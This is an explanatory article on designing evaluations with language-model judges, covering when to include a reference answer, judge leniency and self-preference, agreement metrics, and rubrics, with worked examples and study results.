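# Designing evaluations with language-model judges: when to show the judge the correct answer

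## Language-model judges and the uses of a correct answer

A language-model judge is a language model used to grade or compare the answers of other models. Researchers also call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The person running the evaluation writes a prompt containing a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and the judge returns a verdict, such as "correct", a score of seven out of ten, or a preference for one answer over another. The models being evaluated are the *candidates*, and their answers are *candidate answers*. Many evaluations of chatbots, research agents and coding assistants now depend on these judges, and the designer of such an evaluation has to decide early on whether to show the judge the correct answer.

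### Why judges replaced exact matching and human graders

Computers used to mark answers by comparing strings. Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference answer, ignoring capitalization. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample trivia question that asks whom Roger Federer beat in the 2003 Wimbledon final, with the reference answer "Mark Philippoussis". Exact matching accepts that name but rejects "Federer beat Mark Philippoussis in the final", which is also correct. This problem is common because chat models tend to answer in sentences. On 400 trivia questions, exact matching agreed with the human verdicts 26 percentage points less often than individual human graders agreed with their own majority.

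Numbers cause similar trouble, since a fraction and a decimal can express the same answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, uses a model as judge partly for that reason. Essays and advice have no string to match.

Human graders can handle all of this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes them as the gold standard, but slow and expensive. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) spent an estimated 200 person-hours labelling the feedback that five models had written on 366 faulty student programs. New models arrive every few weeks. A judge can grade the same material at a fraction of the cost, though its verdicts may vary from run to run and someone still has to check them against human ones.

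### One question, graded three ways

Suppose one candidate answers the Wimbledon question with "Mark Philippoussis" and another with "Lleyton Hewitt", an Australian who had won the title the year before.

The evaluator can show the judge a single answer and ask for a score. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a whole-number score from 1 to 10, covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. If the judge reads only the question and "Lleyton Hewitt", nothing in the prompt establishes who lost the final. A judge that did not learn the result in training would have to rely on plausibility, and could score the answer highly because Hewitt is a plausible answer.

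The judge can also read both answers and pick the better one. The comparison helps a little, because a judge that is unsure whether either answer is correct may still find one more likely than the other. However, the order of the answers can affect the verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that one fairly strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the two answers. A common precaution is to run each pair in both orders.

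In the remaining format, the prompt also contains the reference answer. The judge then has to decide whether "Lleyton Hewitt" and "Mark Philippoussis" are the same answer, which takes no knowledge of tennis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends this format for factual tasks where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. It isn't always possible. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports no reference-based results for one of its datasets because no appropriate reference answers exist.

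Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described these formats in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and noted that evaluators can combine them. A *reference answer* is an answer included in the judge's prompt as a standard to grade against. Grading with one is *reference-guided*, and grading without one is *reference-free*.

### What a correct answer is for

A *ground-truth label* is a recorded correct answer, or a recorded correct verdict on a candidate answer, regardless of who sees it. An evaluator can use it in three ways.

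A correct answer becomes a reference answer when it is included in the judge's prompt. The two terms should be kept distinct because a reference answer is whatever the prompt gives as the standard, and it may be wrong or incomplete.

The evaluator can also withhold the label from the judge and use it afterwards to grade the judge's verdicts. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls a collection of prompts, responses and labels kept for this purpose a "golden set".

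Evaluators can also use labels withheld from the judge to correct its total score. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) start from the extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer and so gives every candidate 100%. Most judges do better than this. If a modest labelled sample shows how often a judge errs in each direction, the evaluator can estimate the true total from the reported one, although this does not correct individual verdicts.

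One study can combine these uses. Thakur and colleagues showed their judges the reference answers and then scored the judges against human verdicts that the judges never saw. Their results measure how well those models mark with reference answers, not without them.

Evaluators also have different goals. Most use the judge to grade the candidates. Some want to test the judge itself, because changing the judge could change the results even if every candidate answer stayed the same. On 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, Yang and colleagues measured 90% accuracy for the best judge they tried and 46% for the smallest. A few evaluators want a *peer ranking*, a ranking of models computed from their judgements of one another, as in *EigenBench* (2025), which gives the judges no labels.

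Showing the judge the correct answer seems safe when the purpose is to grade candidates, provided the reference is right, but it is more doubtful for the other purposes. A judge may score well on a test of its judgement by relying on the answer in its prompt, and giving a group of models the same answer leaves little room for disagreement.

### Copying and assessing

A judge is *copying* when its verdict depends on whether the candidate answer matches the reference, regardless of the judge's own knowledge, and *assessing* when its verdict depends on its own examination of the candidate answer. When the prompt includes a correct reference, a competent judge gives the same verdict either way, so nobody can tell from the verdict whether the judge copied or assessed.

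A wrong reference distinguishes a copying judge from an assessing one. If the prompt gives "Lleyton Hewitt" as the correct answer to the Wimbledon question, a copying judge accepts Hewitt and rejects Philippoussis, while an assessing judge that knows the match does the reverse. A wrong answer deliberately substituted for the correct one is called a *swapped reference*.

When correctness means agreement with a reference answer, a judge should apply the reference even if it conflicts with the judge's own knowledge. Otherwise, the marks will depend on which model does the judging. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) hold judges to this standard in *Judging Against the Reference*. Facts change over time and vary between regions, and some datasets contain counterfactual answers on purpose, so a judge that falls back on its own knowledge will mark some answers wrongly.

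Evaluators write prompts to make the judge rely on the correct answer it is given. The prompt in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on generating data for search agents, forbids the judge to attempt the problem or argue for any other answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) adds an instruction, in capitals, not to question the ground-truth answer. Without that emphasis, its judge disputed the problem instead of marking the student's answer.

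Even with the correct answer in the prompt, deciding whether a response matches it takes some judgement. In an error analysis of this setup by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the responses that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the under-specified ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers.

In a test of judgement, copying is a defect. Such a test is supposed to measure *judging competence*: how well a judge tells better answers from worse ones when nobody has shown it which is correct. That is the position the judge will be in wherever no key exists. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, argue that supplying the answer turns judging into comparison, and they offer a simple model of what happens without it. In the model, the judge works out its own answer to the question and accepts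 the candidate answer if the two agree. Let the judge be right with probability *c* on a question with *k* possible answers, and let its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. Then it accepts

- a correct candidate answer with probability *c*
- a wrong candidate answer with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1).

On four-option questions, a judge with *c* = 0.7 accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A judge that guesses (*c* = 0.25) accepts 25% of each, so its verdicts don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A judge that faithfully copies a correct key accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, whatever its value of *c*. So a judge that knows nothing about the subject can still get a perfect score when the key is in its prompt.

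The model is narrow, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A judge can do better than the model predicts because checking is sometimes easier than solving. For example, it may spot wrong units in the answer to a physics problem it could not have solved. A judge can also do worse than predicted, because language models trained on similar data may favor the same wrong option, which would lead the judge to endorse the candidate's mistake more often than the formula predicts.

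### Scoring a judge on 100 verdicts

Take an invented judge that has marked 100 candidate answers. Held-back labels show that 90 of the answers are correct and 10 are wrong.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

*Raw accuracy*, or percent agreement, is the share of verdicts that match the labels. Here it is (88 + 2)/100, or 90%, which looks good.

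The judge accepts 88 of the 90 correct answers, a *sensitivity* (true positive rate) of 97.8%, but rejects only 2 of the 10 wrong answers, a *specificity* (true negative rate) of 20%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the two, (0.978 + 0.200)/2 = 0.589. Random guessing would average 0.5, so this judge is not much better than chance.

A judge that accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also have a raw accuracy of 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. A far better judge that accepted 81 of the 90 correct answers and rejected 9 of the 10 wrong ones would have the same raw accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 0.9. Raw accuracy doesn't distinguish all three judges because it depends mostly on the correct answers, which make up nine-tenths of the set.

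The judge in the table is hypothetical but realistic. Jain and colleagues had 14 models, from 2025 and earlier, check feedback on student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have had a raw accuracy of about 92.5%.

The prompt can cause the same leniency. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), worked examples weighted towards acceptance raised a judge's acceptance rate to 86% on one question-answering dataset, 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus. Examples weighted just as heavily towards rejection left the rate within 1.5 points of the consensus.

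Leniency also makes differences between candidates look smaller. Collot and colleagues show that if a judge makes errors at the same rates on both candidates, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For the judge in the table, *J* is 0.178, so a candidate that is really ten points better appears less than two points better.

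*Cohen's kappa* takes another route and discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from the totals. The judge accepts 96% of answers and 90% are labeled correct, so verdicts unrelated to the labels would agree with them at a rate of 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.868. Kappa is then 0.032/0.132, or about 0.24. The judge that accepts everything gets 0, and the better judge gets 0.59. A similar measure, *Scott's pi*, averages the judge's and the labels' totals before computing chance agreement, and gives 0.23 for the table.

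Researchers disagree about these chance-corrected measures. Thakur and colleagues recommend Scott's pi because it distinguished judges that had similar percent agreement. Collot and colleagues object that such measures shift with the mix of right and wrong answers, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. Their first objection holds for the better judge above. If it had the same error rates on a set with 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, its kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.80, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.9. Balanced accuracy therefore seems safer for comparing judges across datasets. The issue mostly goes away when the judge picks between two answers, since the evaluator can put the better answer in each position half the time.

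### Comparing two rankings

Sometimes only the order of the candidates matters. Suppose the true order of four models, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, but a judge's scores rank them A, C, B, D.

*Spearman's correlation* works from *d*, the number of places by which each model is out, using the formula 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) for *n* models. B and C are each one place out, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. *Kendall's tau* counts pairs instead. Four models make six pairs; the two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both measures run from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. (A variant, tau-b, allows for ties.)

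If the judge had put the worst model first and left the others in order, D, A, B, C, the rankings would agree on three pairs and disagree on three. Tau would be 0 and Spearman's correlation would be −0.2, because squaring *d* gives more weight to one long move. With only four models, both measures are coarse, and a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. Larger sets are more informative. The *EigenBench* ranking of 15 models, for example, differs from the true order on 12 of 105 pairs, which gives a tau of about 0.77.

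A judge can rank candidates correctly even when its scores are wrong, because being equally harsh on all of them doesn't change their order. Thakur and colleagues also tried a crude rule that accepts any reply containing the reference string. Its agreement with human verdicts was only 0.64 (Scott's pi), but its ranking of nine candidates had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking.

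A benchmark can also produce a stable ranking from verdicts that make little sense. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of open-ended questions that turns judges' verdicts into chess-style ratings. The ratings looked almost perfectly stable, but the judges' own scores on criteria such as correctness and style left between 26% and 90% of the variation in their overall verdicts unexplained, depending on the judge.

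## Grading with and without a reference answer

The simplest way to measure the effect of a reference answer is to have one judge grade the same candidate answers with and without the reference in the prompt. On questions with a single correct answer, judges usually agree with human graders much more often when they have a correct reference. The gain depends largely on whether the judge could have answered the question itself.

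### Mathematics answers in MT-Bench

The comparison goes back to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots that Zheng and colleagues released in 2023. They had noticed that GPT-4, when used as a judge, sometimes approved wrong answers to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the answers in the prompt misled it.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested three grading prompts on ten math questions. For each question, GPT-4 compared answers from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts per prompt. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and 3 times when the prompt included a reference answer.

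The reference in the third prompt was GPT-4's own answer, written in a separate call without seeing the candidates' work, so it gave the judge no new knowledge. When GPT-4 solved the problem with the candidates' answers in view, it often repeated their mistakes step for step, and the separate call prevented that. The experiment is therefore evidence about the value of letting a judge solve the problem without seeing the candidates' answers, but it provides little evidence about the value of a correct answer from outside. The experiment was also small, so the difference between 6 and 3 failures could easily be due to chance, though the drop from 14 to 3 is less likely to be.

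MT-Bench uses GPT-4's answers as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked all 40 reference answers and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but a sign error in the reference answer gives 0, and the answer concludes that the three points lie on a line.

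### No Free Labels

Krumdick and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge can grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself. They corrected the MT-Bench references by hand and added 160 new questions, which they called BFF-Bench (Business and Finance Fundamentals). Finance specialists wrote the questions and the reference answers. Each question took about an hour, and the team verified every reference at least twice.

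In one accounting exam question, a business leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the candidate has to show the effect on the accounts for 2023. Under the accounting rule for low-value leases, the business spreads the $21,000 total evenly, at $10,500 a year. The expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875, so the business must record another $4,875 beyond the $3,000 already paid. An answer that charged only the $3,000 would be wrong, but a judge that failed to apply the rule could easily mark it correct.

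Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 candidate answers. Three human graders marked each one, with instructions to fail the whole answer if any part was wrong. The team dropped the 13% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. The smallest, Gemma 2 2B, was left out because it did not reliably follow the required output format. The judges marked 1,036 answers individually and, in 604 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, tried to pick the correct one. They did both tasks with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. To reduce noise, the team ran every judgement five times and took the majority verdict.

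The table gives Cohen's kappa between judges and human graders for answers graded individually. "Failed questions" are those the judge itself answered incorrectly when it was a candidate.

| Judge | All questions: no reference | All: own answer | All: human-written | Failed questions: no reference | Failed: own answer | Failed: human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
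| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Human-written references helped every judge. The effect was largest on the failed questions, where verdicts without a reference were not much better than chance. On the same set of answers, GPT-4o went from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with one. The margin of error is about 0.14 in either direction, so the gain is real, though its exact size is uncertain. A second set of prompts gave similar results.

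Comparing kappa along a row is safer than comparing it between the two halves of the table. Within each half, the judges marked the same answers each time and only the reference changed, but the mix of right and wrong answers, which affects kappa, probably differs between easy and hard questions.

A judge's own answer was a poor substitute for a correct reference. In the pairwise format, compared with grading without a reference, giving GPT-4o its own answer raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had failed. This is what we would expect if a self-written reference reinforces the judge's existing leaning, right or wrong. The MT-Bench result also fits, since GPT-4 could solve at least some of those problems on its own.

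An overall average can hide how much of the grading involves questions the judge itself answered incorrectly. GPT-4o answered 68% of the BFF-Bench questions correctly, so it was poorly equipped to grade nearly a third of them without a reference answer. For Yi 1.5 34B, which answered 36% correctly, the share was almost two-thirds. These are 2024 models, and a current judge would presumably fail fewer of the same questions. But evaluators write harder questions as models improve, and hard questions often separate the best candidates.

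The best-known claim in *No Free Labels* is that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with model-written ones. The results clearly support this when judges grade answers one at a time. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, scored 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with references it wrote itself. On pairs of answers, for which the paper reports F1 scores, the two were about level, at 0.85 for Qwen and 0.86 for GPT-4o. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the right items a judge finds with how many of its finds are right.

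Who wrote the reference didn't matter much. When Krumdick and colleagues gave the judge GPT-4o answers that people had checked and found correct, the advantage of human-written references shrank. They conclude that checking model-written references is enough, which takes less work than writing them from scratch.

The measured gain in agreement from giving judges the reference is probably inflated, because the human graders worked from the same references. Their guidelines told them to treat the reference as correct even where they found an error in it. They also failed answers whose intermediate steps disagreed with the reference. A judge without the reference could not check for those disagreements, so some of its "errors" may only be departures from the reference. This bias is unlikely to account for most of the gain, because specialists had verified the references and designed the questions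 to have unambiguous answers.

The task required more than string matching. When Krumdick and colleagues chose whichever answer in a pair shared more wording with the human-written reference, the best of three standard word-overlap measures reached a kappa of 0.28. GPT-4o, given the same references, reached 0.83 even on the questions it had answered incorrectly.

### Wrong answers that pass

Agreement figures don't say which way a judge errs. Without a reference, most of the evidence points towards leniency.

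The most direct test is *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026), which covers three languages. Kranti and Vajjala first ran calibration experiments to assess each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading. They then varied whether the prompt contained the reference answer and where it appeared. Without the reference, the judges tended to mark incorrect answers as correct. Adding it reversed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with a sample of human annotations showed that the changes were generally improvements.

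The 85% is the maximum share of verdicts that changed, not the share of wrong answers that judges accepted. It is still high, since a perfect answer key would reverse only about half the verdicts of a judge that tossed a coin. To reach 85%, a judge has to be wrong far more often than right, which can happen if most of the candidate answers are wrong and the judge accepts nearly all of them. Kranti and Vajjala recommend that evaluators grade a sample with references before they trust a judge without them.

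The judges of student feedback in Jain and colleagues' study were lopsided in the same way. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a National University of Singapore summary of that study, adds that a model's Elo rating, the chess-style score used to rank chatbots, did not predict how well it spotted bad feedback. Choosing the most popular model as judge is therefore not a reliable remedy.

Judges are also lenient when they give scores instead of verdicts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time and without references. The prompts came from a dataset that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, so the responses differed in quality, but the ratings still clustered near the top of the scale. The paper explains that most responses look strong when a judge reads them in isolation. The ratings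 also changed between runs with the same input. Both faults matter when an evaluator wants to pick the best of several answers from one model, because if most of them get nearly the same high score, the choice depends on noise.

Showing a judge the correct answer can make its grading much more accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), doing so raised one judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of the gain was mechanical, because a correct answer under review repeated the reference.

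References do not always help. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, compared three judges from 2025 and 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2) with human raters. DeepSeek V3.2 with a reference did best, with 91.1% accuracy and a kappa of 0.746. But across the judges, a plain prompt did about as well as the reference-guided one, and better than a prompt that combined the reference with step-by-step reasoning. The reference may add little because recent models can already recognize good language teaching. One expert's answer may also be a weaker guide than the solution to an accounting problem, because teaching tasks have many acceptable answers. The comparison used 48 tasks and answers from a single candidate, which is too little data to distinguish between these explanations.

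### Why the errors fall on questions the judge cannot answer

A judge without a reference can only compare the candidate answer with its own belief about the correct answer. In the solve-and-compare model by Chen and colleagues, the judge's errors therefore fall on the questions it answers incorrectly itself. On those questions, it rejects correct answers because they differ from its own, and it accepts a wrong answer that matches its own mistake.

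That explains where errors occur, but not why judges are lenient. In the model, a fairly capable judge rejects many correct answers and catches most wrong ones, whereas real judges tend to accept nearly everything.

The missing piece may be the one Zheng and colleagues noticed in 2023. The judge reads the candidate answer before or while forming its own belief, and a fluent answer pulls the belief towards it. The model needs only a small change to include this. Suppose the judge simply goes along with the answer in front of it with probability *s*, and otherwise behaves as before. With *c* the chance that it can answer the question and *k* the number of options, it then accepts

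- a correct answer with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*
- a wrong answer with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1).

For *c* = 0.7, *k* = 4 and *s* = 0.75, the judge accepts 92.5% of correct answers and 77.5% of wrong ones, instead of 70% and 10%. This is much closer to how the judges of student feedback behaved. The value of *s* is only illustrative, and in practice it would vary by question. It is probably higher where the judge is unsure, because the judge then has no firm belief to weigh against a confident explanation.

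Having the judge write its own answer before it sees the candidate's work reduces *s* but doesn't affect *c*, which is why GPT-4o's own answers didn't help on questions it could not solve. A correct reference from an outside source addresses both problems, because the judge can compare the candidate's answer with the reference instead of relying on its own solution.

Sometimes a judge needs the reference answer no matter how capable it is. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent, for example what text a terminal will print after a command. A judge can tell whether the predicted text looks plausible, but it often cannot work out what a particular machine actually printed. The accompanying benchmark therefore has its judges score predictions against the recorded output.

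A judge that is given a reference answer still doesn't rely on it entirely. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that scores become unreliable when the reference contradicts the answer the judge would otherwise treat as correct. If the reference is correct, these conflicts should occur mainly on questions the judge would get wrong, which is where a reference is most useful.

### Do references remove self-preference?

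*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. It could distort the ranking when a model grades a group of candidates that includes itself. A reference answer gives the judge a fixed standard, which should reduce this bias.

Early evidence that judges favor their own answers was weak. Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with people's and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. But both judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. They declined to draw a conclusion.

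Krumdick and colleagues had labels for every answer, so they could examine the judges' errors directly. A judge with a self-preference should accept more wrong answers, and reject fewer correct ones, when the answers are its own. On average, the judges accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers than of other models', whatever reference they had. The gap was especially large when they had no reference or used their own answer as one. Human-written references lowered both kinds of error and narrowed the gap, but did not close it.

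Some of this gap may come from repeated mistakes rather than favoritism. A model that gets a question wrong as a candidate will often make the same mistake when judging, so it can pass its own wrong answer without any bias toward its own style. A correct reference should remove this part of the gap, but a bias toward familiar phrasing could remain. The error rates alone are not enough to separate the two effects, but they do suggest that using a judge's own answer as the reference is a bad idea when that judge is also a candidate.

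*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) also used the same models to answer questions and to grade the answers. Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1 70B answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, and each model then graded all the answers with the reference in view. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Llama's verdicts on its own answers had a kappa of 0.74 with the human majority. The much smaller Mistral had a kappa of 0.78 on the same answers. The difference is too small to establish self-preference, and kappa does not show whether Llama was too lenient or too strict with its own answers. But the result gives no reason to think that the reference made Llama a better judge of its own answers than another model.

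With reference answers in their prompts, the three judges as a panel were, if anything, too strict. By majority vote, they scored the candidate at or below the human score in all nine combinations of candidate and dataset. The largest shortfall was on Llama's TruthfulQA answers, which people scored at 55% and the panel at 48%.

### Agreement between judges with the same key

Judges given the same reference answer agree only up to a point. Badshah and Sajjad's three judges were unanimous on 91% to 96% of the answers to HotpotQA, where the correct answers are mostly short, and on 86% to 90% for TriviaQA, but on only 72% to 75% for TruthfulQA. Human graders with the same references were unanimous more often on every dataset, including 82% to 86% on TruthfulQA. Even with the reference, each judge had to decide whether a long, differently worded answer meant the same thing.

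Judges given the same answer key can also differ in how strictly they apply it. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of how three judges marked mathematics answers against the correct solutions. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15% and never rejected a correct answer. GPT-4o never accepted a wrong answer but had a false negative rate of 10%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 0%. All the errors involved units. The key evidently left open whether an answer with missing or different units should pass, and some judges were too lenient about this while another was too strict. Scores from different judges would therefore not be comparable, even though each judge had the correct answers.

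Evaluators have begun to plan for this. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives three judges from different developers the same case, reference solution and essay. Because the judges may differ in severity, it takes the median of their scores. The judges also mark three controls for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts. The controls help anchor the scale, and should expose a judge that rewards anything written like a legal opinion. They don't test whether a judge knows the law, since a judge can mark each one correctly by comparing it with the reference.

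Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each give the right verdict 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and when they agree, they will be right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every answer but still be right only 80% of the time, so the second judge adds nothing.

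A shared key pushes judges towards the second case. Three judges that copy the same key will agree perfectly even if the key is wrong. Their agreement comes from reading the key in the same way, so it doesn't show whether any of them could have found the error alone. The same applies to people. The human graders in *No Free Labels* and *Reference-Guided Verdict* had the references, as did those of Thakur and colleagues, who were instructed to mark like a teacher grading an exam. High agreement with such graders supports using a judge that will always have a key, but it is much weaker support for using the same judge without one.

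Judges that grade without a reference answer are not independent either, because models tend to make similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by a dedicated judging model on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three general-purpose language models repeated its verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent errors. Pooling the three models' verdicts did not help much. Across the study's datasets, their median verdict was never more accurate than the best single judge, although the comparison favored that judge because the researchers picked it on the same data.

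Giving judges a reference answer can also change which one performs best. In *No Free Labels*, Phi 4 had a kappa of 0.27 without a reference, far below GPT-4o's 0.47. With human-written references, Phi 4 reached 0.72, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.68. An evaluator who tested both judges with references and then used the winner on questions without them could well choose the wrong model.

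## Choosing what reference to give the judge

A judge can check an answer only against its prompt and what it already knows, so the form of a reference matters as well as its accuracy. An evaluator might supply a name, a list of acceptable names, a worked solution or a marking scheme. Instead of an answer, the evaluator can also supply the source document that the candidate should have relied on, such as the article behind a summary.

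| Material | What the judge can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Short final answer | Whether the conclusion matches | The reasoning, and correct answers that differ from the recorded one |
| List of acceptable answers | Whether the answer matches any of them | Correct answers that nobody listed |
| Worked solution | Where the reasoning departs from a correct route | Other correct routes, and how much each step is worth |
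| Rubric | Whether the answer meets each criterion, and for how many points | Merits and errors that no criterion covers |
| Source document | Whether each statement has support | Whether the answer selected the right things to say |

### Worked solutions and rubrics

A worked solution can supply knowledge that the question lacks. In *GPBam*, the German law benchmark, the case descriptions average 924 words and four cited legal provisions, while the reference solutions average 7,080 words and 52 provisions. But a worked solution doesn't specify how many points each step deserves. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade law exams, describes a mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script using the same worked solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

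A *rubric* breaks the expected answer into criteria and assigns points to each. One olympiad problem in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Its rubric gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three further steps. Either of two standard proofs is accepted for the last step. An answer that stops after the first of those three steps can earn at most 3 of the 7 points.

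Ma and colleagues had experts grade 435 model-written proofs on this scale. Six models then graded the proofs with a worked solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how many points away from the experts' scores each judge's scores were on average.

| Judge | Neither | Worked solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
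| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the worked solution did. Adding the solution to the scheme lowered the error only for o3, and most of the differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error. The scheme seems to help by showing how far a partial proof has got. Without the scheme or the solution, o3 scored the weakest proofs 1.7 points too high on average and the best ones 0.8 points lower than it did with both.

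Part of this gain comes from the judge sharing marking conventions with the human graders, who had used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, even one that the same model had written from the same prompt, its accuracy fell. This hardly matters to an evaluator who wants to reproduce a particular exam's marks, but the figures probably overstate how much a rubric helps a judge tell whether a proof is right. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on 48 olympiad solutions with deliberately planted errors. They found that, even with a scheme, none of the models agreed with the expert grades as closely as two expert graders agreed with each other.

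Results for professional tasks are more favorable. For *PRBench* (2025), experts and models decided whether responses to 101 tasks met each criterion of an expert-written rubric. The judges o4-mini and GPT-4.1 had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, who had a kappa of 0.59 with each other. This shows that a model can apply the criteria about as consistently as a specialist, but not that the criteria cover everything that matters.

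A rubric can also be too narrow. The human graders of the olympiad proofs had instructions to credit valid proofs that differed from the rubric's approach. Given the same freedom, o3 was more accurate than under strict instructions (an error of 0.96 against 1.10), but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were less accurate because they gave too many points. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to align judges with human graders, but found no study that tested an automatic grader on such alternative solutions.

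### Source documents

A judge cannot detect some errors without the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information to determine the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

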